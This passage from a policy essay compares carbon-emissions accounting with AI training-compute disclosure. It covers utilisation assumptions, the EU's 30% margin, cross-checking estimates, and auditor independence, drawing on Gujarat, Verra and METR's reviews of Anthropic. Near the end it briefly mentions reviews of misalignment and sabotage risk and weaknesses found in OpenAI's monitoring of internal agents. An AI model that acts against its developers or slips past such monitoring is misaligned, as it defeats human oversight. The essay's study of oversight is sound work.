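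The carbon record supports this. The technology companies' omissions were often in their largest Scope 3 categories, and the plant sellers often kept access to the plants they had sold. For compute, the equivalent warning sign is a model with a low compute total, a large private teacher model and unusually strong test results.

### What an itemised report would fix

Casper and colleagues propose an itemised report in which developers would list each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, with its purpose, the calculation and the final figure. Under the EU guidelines, providers should already document their assumptions and method, but they don't have to report the size of what they leave out.

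With the five figures from the worked example, a regulator could calculate all three totals itself. It wouldn't have to decide in advance which boundary was right, and it could recalculate old totals if the rules changed. It could also compare developers that had followed different guidance.

Disclosure rules could usefully borrow from the draft Scope 3 rule and make developers estimate every exclusion, however roughly. In the example, the EU rule leaves out 2.4 × 10^25 of the 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 69%. A 5% limit on exclusions would be far too strict for compute, since there are good reasons for some exemptions, but a regulator that saw the 69% would know to ask about the teacher. Developers should find estimating exclusions easier than the bakery does, because much of the excluded compute ran on chips whose use they log.

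Itemising can't reveal an activity that the developer never lists, and it doesn't settle whether a particular experiment was safety research or capability research. It also misses models that developers judge to be below the threshold and so don't report. A regulator could reduce that last problem by setting a lower threshold for the itemised list than for the safety duties. If developers had to file the list once parameter updates passed 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the model in the example would appear in the register under every version of the count, and the regulator could decide for itself whether the model had crossed 10^25.

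## Whether estimated figures are accurate enough

A regulator could see from an itemised list which activities a developer counted, but most of the numbers would still be estimates. How much error a regulator can accept depends on how close the total is to a threshold and on the consequences of crossing it. If a developer reports 5 × 10^26 FLOP, an error of 30% still leaves the model far above the EU threshold. If it reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the same error could determine whether it has to assess the model for systemic risk.

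### How far off an emission factor can be

A default emission factor is an average over many companies or power stations, used in place of a measurement of one company's emissions. The bakery's meter records its electricity accurately, so almost all the uncertainty in its 350 tonnes comes from the factor. The bakery used the US average, but carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between US grid regions, according to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*. If the bakery is on one of the cleanest grids, its true emissions might be less than half of what it reported.

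Errors in an emission factor don't average out. If a retailer misreads the meters in a few of its 300 shops, some readings will be too high and others too low, so the errors tend to offset each other. But if it applies a factor that is 20% too high to all 300 shops, its total is 20% too high. The trend can still be right, because a 10% cut in electricity use appears as a 10% cut in emissions as long as the factor stays the same. When the factor changes, reported emissions change even if electricity use doesn't.

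Factors based on spending are rougher. The company multiplies the money it spent by the average emissions per dollar in the supplier's industry. The same white paper works through the case of a company that spends $100,000 a year on access to a frontier AI model:

| Method | Estimated emissions |
|---|---|
| Money spent × industry average | 13.4 tonnes |
| Amount of text processed × modelled energy use | 3.7–5.4 tonnes |
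| The AI provider's own figures | 3.2–4.5 tonnes |

The spending method gives the highest result because frontier models are expensive, so each dollar spent on them buys less electricity than the industry average. If the provider sold access below cost, the method could underestimate electricity use instead. The example is stylised and doesn't show how large such errors usually are.

Better data can change an estimate by much more than that. One 2019 estimate of the emissions from training a language model turned out to be 88 times too high when Google researchers recalculated it using the company's own data on its hardware, data centre efficiency and electricity. Because they worked at Google, the researchers also had an interest in a low figure.

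GHG Protocol has proposed ranking emission factors for electricity by how closely they match the place and time of use. Companies would have to use the most precise factor that is free, public and from a credible source. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) reports mixed views on the proposal. Some respondents warned that the most detailed factor isn't always the most accurate, and that two companies on the same grid could still report different figures if one bought better data.

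### Two figures for the same electricity

Suppose a manufacturer uses 100,000 MWh of electricity in a year on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. Its location-based figure is:

100,000 MWh × 0.4 tonnes per MWh = 40,000 tonnes

If the manufacturer buys renewable energy certificates for all 100,000 MWh, its market-based figure is zero. Its location-based figure doesn't change, because it is based on the grid that the factory draws on and not on what the manufacturer paid for. Both figures follow the rules and are calculated correctly.

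If the certificates cover only 60,000 MWh, the manufacturer needs an emission factor for the other 40,000. Ideally it uses the residual mix, which is the average emission factor for electricity that nobody has claimed through a contract or certificate. With a residual mix of 0.5 tonnes per MWh, the market-based figure is 20,000 tonnes. The grid average would give 16,000, but it includes wind and solar power that certificate buyers have already claimed, so two companies would take credit for the same clean electricity. GHG Protocol has proposed that companies without residual mix data use a factor for fossil-fuel power instead of the grid average.

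Certificates can greatly affect whether companies appear to be meeting their climate targets. Bjørn and colleagues (2022), in *Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets*, studied 115 companies with targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a body that checks corporate targets against the Paris climate agreement. The companies' combined Scope 2 emissions appeared to fall by about 31% between 2015 and 2019, but by only about 10% without the reductions claimed through certificates. Bjørn and colleagues calculated that if companies kept using certificates at this rate, 42% of their promised Scope 2 cuts would not reduce real emissions.

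That conclusion depends on the premise that buying certificates rarely leads to a new wind or solar farm. This is reasonable for most certificates, which are often cheap and come from existing plants, but it would be wrong for a long-term contract that lets a developer finance a new plant. The market-based method can give a figure of zero emissions in either case.

### Matching electricity hour by hour

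Companies can currently match certificates to their electricity use over a whole year, so a factory that runs all night can cover its use with certificates from a solar farm. In October 2025, GHG Protocol began consulting on hourly matching for large companies, which would rule this out. Their clean power would also have to come from a source that could plausibly deliver electricity to them.

If the manufacturer buys only solar certificates and uses half its electricity after dark, those certificates would no longer cover the 50,000 MWh it uses at night. At a residual mix of 0.5 tonnes per MWh, its market-based figure would rise from zero to 25,000 tonnes, although nothing at the factory or the solar farm had changed.

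The proposal would still allow some estimates. A company without hourly meter readings could use a standard profile, which is an assumed pattern of consumption over the day. Most companies would be exempt from hourly matching, and another clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that only 22% of respondents, and 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. Opponents worried most that the rule would discourage companies from buying clean energy, or would be hard to administer and audit. Many also thought the current method already serves its purpose, which is to show what a company buys rather than which power it physically uses.

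In July 2026 the GHG Protocol's Independent Standards Board sent the proposal back for more work. The Protocol says its technical group must develop several market-based approaches that reflect different views of how corporate purchases reduce emissions. The result will go into the joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. Enviliance's *GHG Protocol and ISO to Integrate Corporate GHG Accounting Standards* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected date for the final version. Until then, companies can keep matching annually.

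SBTi also made hourly matching optional for now, Trellis reports. Its new rules will still require major electricity users to disclose how closely their use matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* (Wright, 2026). A company could then keep its annual certificates, but readers would learn how well they match its hourly electricity use.

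### Separate statements for physical and contractual figures

A broader proposal would stop companies from mixing different kinds of figures. GHG Protocol's *Actions and Market Instruments Phase 1 Progress Update White Paper* (2026) sets out four statements:

- A physical inventory of emissions from the company's operations and value chain.
- A market-based inventory, which reflects contracts and certificates and could extend beyond electricity to products such as low-carbon steel and aviation fuel.
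- An impact statement, which estimates how much the company's actions changed global emissions compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- Indicators in other units, such as the share of purchases that meet a clean-energy standard.

The manufacturer would report 40,000 tonnes of electricity emissions in the physical inventory and zero in the market-based one. If it had also helped pay for a wind farm abroad, it might estimate in the impact statement that this prevented 10,000 tonnes. It could not properly subtract the 10,000 from the 40,000, because the 40,000 is a share of actual emissions and the 10,000 is an estimate of how much higher emissions would have been without its contribution.

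GHG Protocol describes the physical inventory as the foundation of the report, but it hasn't decided whether the new statements should be mandatory or how much they may overlap. It plans to consult on a full draft in 2027.

The NewClimate Institute, a climate policy think tank, supports separate statements but expects some companies to advertise whichever figure looks best. It wants companies to show the physical inventory whenever they quote a figure from another statement. It would also limit the impact statement to projects outside the company's value chain, since otherwise a company could report the same purchase in two statements and readers might subtract it twice.

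Compute has no direct equivalent of a certificate that a developer could buy to report a total of zero, but a developer can still mix physical and adjusted figures. If regulators adopted the exemption for safety work that Casper and colleagues suggest, a developer that used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and classed 2 × 10^24 as safety work would report 9 × 10^24. If the developer published the full amount and the deduction separately, a regulator could reject the deduction without asking for a new estimate.

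### Two formulas for training compute

The European Commission lets providers choose any method of estimating training compute that meets its accuracy standard, and its guidelines describe two. The hardware method starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

The architecture method starts from the model. For many large language models, it comes down to:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

In both, C is the training compute in FLOP. The other symbols, with values for an invented training run, are:

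| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of chips | 20,000 |
| L | Length of the run in seconds | 60 days, or 5.184 × 10^6 seconds |
| H | Peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second | 9.89 × 10^14 |
| U | Utilisation, the average share of peak speed achieved | 40% |
| P | Number of parameters in the model | 4 × 10^11 |
| D | Number of tokens (fragments of text) used for training | 1.6 × 10^13 |

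The hardware method gives 20,000 × 5.184 × 10^6 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4, or about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The architecture method gives 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The two results differ by about 7%.

The 6 in the second formula is approximately the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more.

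This shortcut leaves out some computation that grows with the length of each piece of text. The omission is usually small. Erben and colleagues report that the shortcut gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. They warn that the gap would widen if developers trained mostly on very long texts.

Developers also have to apply the formula separately to each phase of training. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate many answers and be trained on only some of them. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, because there is no backward step. If the example model generated 5 × 10^12 tokens and was then trained on 10^12 of them, generation would take 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training 2.4 × 10^24. A developer that counted only the training tokens would miss more than half of the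 compute in that phase.

### Utilisation as compute's emission factor

The hardware method has the same weakness as the bakery's calculation. The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and can look up their peak speed, but it may have to assume the utilisation. In the example, the assumption changes the total like this:

| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 30% | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
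| 40% | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Language model training typically runs chips at between 20% and 60% of their peak speed, according to Erben and colleagues. Chips fall short mainly because they wait for data to arrive from memory or from other chips. When this percentage, called the utilisation, is unknown, Epoch AI's 2022 guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks.

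The European Commission assumed 50% utilisation in its worked examples. One is an image model trained for 200,000 hours on A100 chips, with an assumed peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, the run took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, just above the level at which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose. At Epoch's default of 40%, the total would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below that level.

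A developer can get a more accurate figure than a default value by measuring how fast its own run processes text. Regulators could therefore require measured utilisation for any run near a threshold and accept default values only for much smaller runs.

### What a 30% margin allows

The European Commission requires a compute estimate that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin allows for the difficulty of estimating compute before a run has finished.

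Suppose a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the report could meet the accuracy standard even though the model was above the 10^25 threshold. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25. Conversely, a provider that reports 1.4 × 10^25 may be slightly below the threshold.

Changing assumed utilisation from 40% to 30% or 50% changes the total by a quarter, which uses up most of the 30% margin before any other error. The margin also gives a provider near the threshold some choice over whether to notify. If its chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations at full speed, its estimate would be 7.8 × 10^24 at 30% utilisation and 1.01 × 10^25 at 39%. These estimates are within 30% of each other, but only the higher one leads to a notification.

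Carbon regulators demand much more precision when money depends on the result. Under the strictest tier of the EU ETS monitoring rules, the operator of a plant that burns standard commercial fuels must determine the amount burned to within 1.5%. A compute permit market would need similar precision, but the Commission's 30% margin is 20 times as wide.

An error of 30% is tolerable for a disclosure rule, because training runs have grown so fast that it is equivalent to about two months of growth. The choice of reporting boundary matters more. In the earlier example, the total for one model varied more than four-fold across three ways of counting. A regulator could handle doubtful cases by asking providers to notify it whenever the top of their estimated range passes 10^25. Some providers slightly below the threshold would then have to file, but they could use the same filing to explain why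 the extra duties shouldn't apply.

### Low-precision numbers and sparse models

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and using fewer bits makes it less precise. Halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

Counting all operations equally, whatever their number format, makes sense if the total is meant to indicate capability. Erben and colleagues report that a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of 16-bit operations. If regulators gave an 8-bit operation half the weight of a 16-bit one, a developer could halve its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and still have almost the same model.

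The developer must still use the right peak speed. If the chips in the example ran 8-bit operations, H would be about twice as high, and at 40% utilisation the total would be 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer that mistakenly took the 16-bit speed from the data sheet would report about half that. Many runs mix number formats, so the developer has to calculate the compute for each format separately.

Very low precision is harder to handle. Some experimental models replace most multiplications with simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall to as little as 0.16. The example run would drop from 3.8 × 10^25 to about 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU threshold. But they derived the 0.16 from energy savings, which aren't the same as a reduction in operations. The AI Act also has a gap, because it counts floating-point operations but not integer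 operations, while the three US state laws count both.

For sparse models, the estimate also depends on which parameters are counted. In a mixture-of-experts model, the most common kind of sparse model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many sections. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion are active for any one token. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters and 6 × 10^25 with all of them, which is 18 times as much and well above the EU threshold.

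Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active parameters, since the chips perform no operations on the others. This counts operations correctly, but it also lets developers build much larger models without reporting more compute, so a regulator should ask for both active and total parameter counts.

### Reporting both methods

Erben and colleagues propose that developers estimate their compute by both methods and that regulators investigate when the results diverge. When outsiders have had to guess some of the inputs, the two methods have usually agreed to within a factor of two. Across 23 pairs of estimates in Epoch AI's database, they typically differed by a factor of about 1.4. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

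Requiring a ten-fold gap as evidence of a breach is too lenient for models near a threshold. Suppose the developer in the example claims to have trained on only 3.3 × 10^12 tokens. The architecture method then gives 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, while the hardware method still gives 4.1 × 10^25. This gap is only about five-fold, so it wouldn't count as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates rarely differ by more than a factor of two, so a regulator should start asking questions when the gap is larger than that.

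The two methods can also agree for an uninteresting reason. Developers often calculate utilisation by working out how many operations the model needed and dividing by the number the chips could have performed at full speed:

U = (6 · P · D) ÷ (N · L · H)

If a developer puts this value of U into the hardware formula, N, L and H cancel out and the result is again 6 · P · D, so the second estimate adds no information to the first.

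A regulator can avoid this by asking for the inputs and calculating U from them. In the original example, the implied utilisation is about 37%, which is normal, but with the false token count it drops to about 8%. Either the developer wasted most of its chips' time or it did more training than it declared. A very low figure can have an innocent cause, such as a failed run or chips that were also serving users, but the developer should have records to show it.

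The DeepSeek figures show why those inputs have to include the number format. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. The architecture estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies that the chips ran at about 33% of their 16-bit peak speed. However, DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, and the same estimate implies only about 17% of the 8-bit peak. A regulator who assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak would estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the architecture estimate, even though nobody had misreported anything.

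Erben and colleagues would take the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the final figure. This type of average is closer to the lower value. For estimates of 7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 9.3 × 10^24, which is below the EU threshold, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above it. A developer would benefit from keeping one estimate low, so using the higher estimate would be safer unless the developer can explain the difference.

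A third estimate, based on electricity use, would make it harder for a developer to falsify both sets of records consistently. If each chip in the example drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run would use about 40,000 MWh. Another company issues the electricity bill, and a bill for 40,000 MWh would be hard to reconcile with a claim that only 5,000 chips were running.

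### Whether compute is metered like a smokestack

Compute is less fully measured than Christoph's description of it as "metered, logged and billed" suggests. The monitor in a power station's chimney measures everything needed to calculate the emissions, but a data centre's logs record only chips and hours. The chips' peak speed comes from a data sheet and their utilisation from a calculation. A compute total is therefore more like the bakery's electricity figure, which multiplies a good meter reading by a less certain factor.

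Software called a profiler can count a model's operations more directly, but Epoch AI found that profilers often count too many or too few and miss some kinds of operation. Some count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while chip makers usually count it as two, so two developers could report totals that differ by a factor of two because of their software settings. A disclosure rule needs to specify which convention to use. Measurement is also harder when several jobs share a chip, because current tools can't show how much of the chip's utilisation comes from each job.

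Compute is still easier to estimate than most of a company's Scope 3 emissions. A developer usually holds all the records for its own training run, and hardware failures have little effect on the total. While Meta was training Llama 3, chip failures occurred about every three hours and lowered utilisation by an estimated 1%.

The hardware also sets an upper limit on training compute. The 20,000 chips in the example can't perform more than about 10^26 operations in 60 days, even if the developer has estimated utilisation badly. A company can't calculate a similar limit on methane leaks from a count of its valves and tanks.

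A plant with good fuel records can calculate its CO2 emissions from burning fuel to within a few per cent. A developer can't estimate its training compute that accurately if it has to assume its hardware utilisation.

Compute is hardest to estimate when it runs on someone else's chips, for example when a developer buys training data written by a competitor's model. If the developer knows the amount of text, it can guess the model's number of active parameters and multiply the two to estimate the compute. If it knows only the price, it has to convert dollars into FLOP, much as a company with only an invoice converts dollars into tonnes of emissions. A regulator should expect errors of several-fold in that part of the total, and could ask the company that sold the data for a better figure.

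## Whether auditors chosen and paid by the company can be relied on

A regulator that collects chip counts, running times and number formats still needs an auditor to compare them with the developer's records. In carbon reporting, the company usually hires the auditor, and large AI developers will do the same under the Illinois audit rule. This creates a conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Economists ran a test at factories in western India to see how much this conflict matters and whether a regulator can fix it.

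### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of plants that could pollute heavily. Each plant hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and sends the results to the state regulator. Auditors must renew their certification every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certification for a false report. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping the measurements.

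Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants. For 233 of them, picked at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, which covered the work and left a small profit.
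- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. They called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other 240 plants continued to hire their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for smoke particles, but when the researchers rechecked a sample, 59% of the readings were above the limit. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

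| Smoke-particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants in the reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to pass a reading that was actually over the limit, though they still passed some. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

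About six months after the last audits, plants in the reformed system had also cut their pollution to 0.21 standard deviations below that of the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group enlarge the difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

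The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator saves its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about one plant in ten by cutting off its water or electricity.

More government inspections did not have the same effect. A companion report by the same researchers, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), gives preliminary results from doubling official inspections at some plants, from about two a year to four. Inspectors issued more citations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers attribute this to the several steps that remain between a visit and a punishment.

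Duflo and colleagues introduced their audit reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The accuracy bonus and the back-checks may each have helped. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Auditors at plants outside the reformed system also became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants, apparently because they realised their work might be checked.

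The experiment covered local air and water pollution in one Indian state, not greenhouse gas reports. A back-checker could repeat each measurement at the same spot with the same kind of equipment, which is not possible for most of a company's carbon inventory. The reforms also did nothing about plants that filed no audit. In both groups, these made up around 30% of plants in a given year, about the same as before.

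### Auditors of carbon offsets

The market for offset credits has none of the Gujarat reforms. The project developer picks the auditor, negotiates the fee and pays it. In 2025 Cary Coglianese, a law professor, and Cynthia Giles, a former senior official at the US Environmental Protection Agency, examined 95 projects on the register run by Verra, the largest in the voluntary market. Earlier research had found that all 95 significantly overstated their climate benefits, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025). Coglianese and Giles checked whether a few bad auditors had approved them, and found that 21 of the 33 auditors then active with Verra had worked on at least one.

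Auditors of carbon offsets have to make many judgements, because the emissions that would have occurred without the project are hypothetical. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted more than 100 judgements in a single audit (*Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds*, 2025). An auditor who slightly favours the client in each one can approve a large overstatement without lying.

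Verra replied that Coglianese and Giles had chosen projects they already knew to be overstated from the 2,485 on its register. It said that four auditors were responsible for most of the approvals where problems had emerged, and that it had suspended four auditors over 37 rice-growing projects. It blamed the cookstove cases on alleged fraud by the former chief executive of the company behind them. Verra also defended the payment system, saying that the party seeking certification pays in almost every industry and questioning who else would.

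In a reply reprinted in REDD-Monitor's *Caveat emptor*, Coglianese and Giles said they had never presented the 95 projects as typical. They argued that it didn't matter whether each overstatement came from crime or honest error, because auditors signed off either way. They added that Verra can't easily push auditors to be tougher, because its own fees depend on the number of credits.

Verra is right that the sample can't show how often auditors fail. The count of 21 auditors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 95 projects went through 305 audits, an average of about nine for each of the 33 auditors, and most auditors in a market that small would appear in any such sample. The finding does rule out blaming the failures on one or two rogue firms. It doesn't show that client payment caused them, since there was no comparison group with auditors paid some other way; the evidence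 on cause comes from Gujarat.

The auditors' trade association said in its own defence that an auditor's job is to check whether a project followed the registry's method, and that the registry is responsible for the credits. An AI auditor would be in the same position, so a developer that leaves its teacher model out of a compute total, as the EU guidelines allow, should pass an honest audit against those guidelines.

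### Verifiers in emissions trading

Power stations and factories in the EU ETS also choose and pay their verifiers, so payment by the client can't fully explain the trouble with offsets. These verifiers have much less room for judgement, because a public authority approves the plant's monitoring plan before the year begins. They can also compare the reported total with fuel invoices, and they must treat errors of 5% or more of that total as material, or 2% or more at plants that emit over 500,000 tonnes a year.

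Offset sales and emissions trading also differ in the interests of the people around the verifier. Everyone in an offset sale gains from a higher reported reduction, while in emissions trading the plant gains from lower reported emissions but the regulator wants an accurate figure. If a plant fails to submit a satisfactory verified report, the regulator can estimate its emissions itself, and the plant needs allowances to cover that estimate. The national body that accredits verifiers also reviews their work, and a verifier that approves an inaccurate report to please a client risks suspension.

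Even so, a cap and a verification requirement don't guarantee honest figures. In March 2022 China's environment ministry publicly accused four firms working in its national carbon market of misconduct. It said some had treated verification as a formality and others had falsified or altered coal test results. A power station that reports less carbon in its coal needs fewer allowances. The ministry found the cases by sending its own inspection teams, whose role was similar to that of Gujarat's back-checkers.

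### Limited and reasonable assurance

Most company inventories have no approved monitoring plan, and no regulator repeats the work, so readers depend on the assurance provider and on how much checking it agreed to do. For limited assurance of the bakery's 350 tonnes, a reviewer might interview the staff who compiled the figure, redo the multiplication and ask why the total had changed since last year. For reasonable assurance, the reviewer would also trace a sample of entries back to the utility bills, test whether the bakery's controls catch mistakes, and probably visit the site.

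Accounting firms have mostly followed ISAE 3410, an international standard from 2012, while engineering and certification firms often use ISO 14064-3. ISSA 5000, a broader standard for sustainability reports, replaces ISAE 3410 for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. These standards require reviewers to be independent and to manage conflicts of interest, but they let the company choose and pay its reviewer. Moving from limited to reasonable assurance therefore adds more checking by a reviewer with the same conflict of interest.

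There is little good evidence on whether assured inventories contain fewer errors than unassured ones, because researchers rarely have a true figure to compare with the reported one. They can count how often companies correct earlier totals, but more corrections could mean either worse accounts or better checks, since reviewers make companies correct mistakes that might otherwise go unnoticed. Duflo and colleagues could measure accuracy in Gujarat only because they paid for a second set of readings.

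An assurance provider could review a compute total much as it would the bakery's. It could trace chip-hours back to the job logs, recalculate utilisation and check the number formats. But it couldn't make the total more precise than the counting method allows. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so even reasonable assurance would mean that the developer had followed the method, not that the figure was right to within 5%.

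### Who checks AI developers now

None of the AI laws described earlier requires a developer to hire an auditor yet, so most outside checks happen because developers invite them. METR, a non-profit, has done several of the most detailed checks. It takes no money from developers for this work, but it accepts free use of their models.

METR's access has grown quickly. In October 2025 Anthropic published a trial report on the risk that its models might act against their developer's intentions, along with an internal review and one by METR (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*). In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot in which METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).

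METR is willing to criticize the work it reviews. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. It concluded that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims that their developer didn't intend. METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling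 out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reviewers called their own review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they were assessing the company's account of its evidence, much as a limited assurance provider does. The review was still useful, because examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than outsiders would have believed.

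Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove any part of it. In this case it did neither, and it prompted only minor changes. But readers know about this right only because METR disclosed it, and they couldn't have known about a review that Anthropic had blocked.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's next project, which was much more thorough. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

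Readers can't check that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether they mattered to its findings, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. That right is worth copying, because without it readers of a redacted audit can't tell whether the omissions matter.

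Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable, but that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was close to the audit that Lifland wants every developer to undergo. Even if Anthropic had an innocent reason, a developer that can cancel such a check can decide which of its figures anyone verifies.

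METR also showed why private access matters. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

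A figure just under a threshold should be checked more closely, as the bunched readings in Gujarat show. Anthropic did not hide its doubts from METR, and nothing in these reviews suggests that it invented a number. But the public statement was more reassuring than the private version, and only someone with access to the private version could have noticed the difference.

### How independent METR is

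In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators placed inside the company "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article for a Japanese news site. The headline adds that Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis. The November assessment shows that a company can leave an evaluator's conclusions unchanged and still remove most of the evidence for them.

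Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies and that it shares a building with people who work for them. It also receives free use of models, which is worth money. Gyges traces part of METR's funding, through an intermediary, to a donor organisation whose main backers have invested in Anthropic.

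These ties would matter less if METR had any power of its own. A bank can't remove its supervisor, who works for the government, but Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Bot Mutiny notes METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An AI evaluator that refuses payment can't lose a fee, as auditors in Gujarat could for reporting too much pollution, but it can still lose access for publishing too much.

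METR's record so far is better than this would predict, since it has criticised Anthropic's reports several times and been invited back. METR also spent three weeks with Redwood Research, another safety organisation, testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally, and they found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this. METR and Redwood care about their reputations and about AI safety, but a commercial auditor with dozens of clients might behave differently. A legal duty has to work with the auditors that companies would prefer to hire.

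### Proposals for AI auditors

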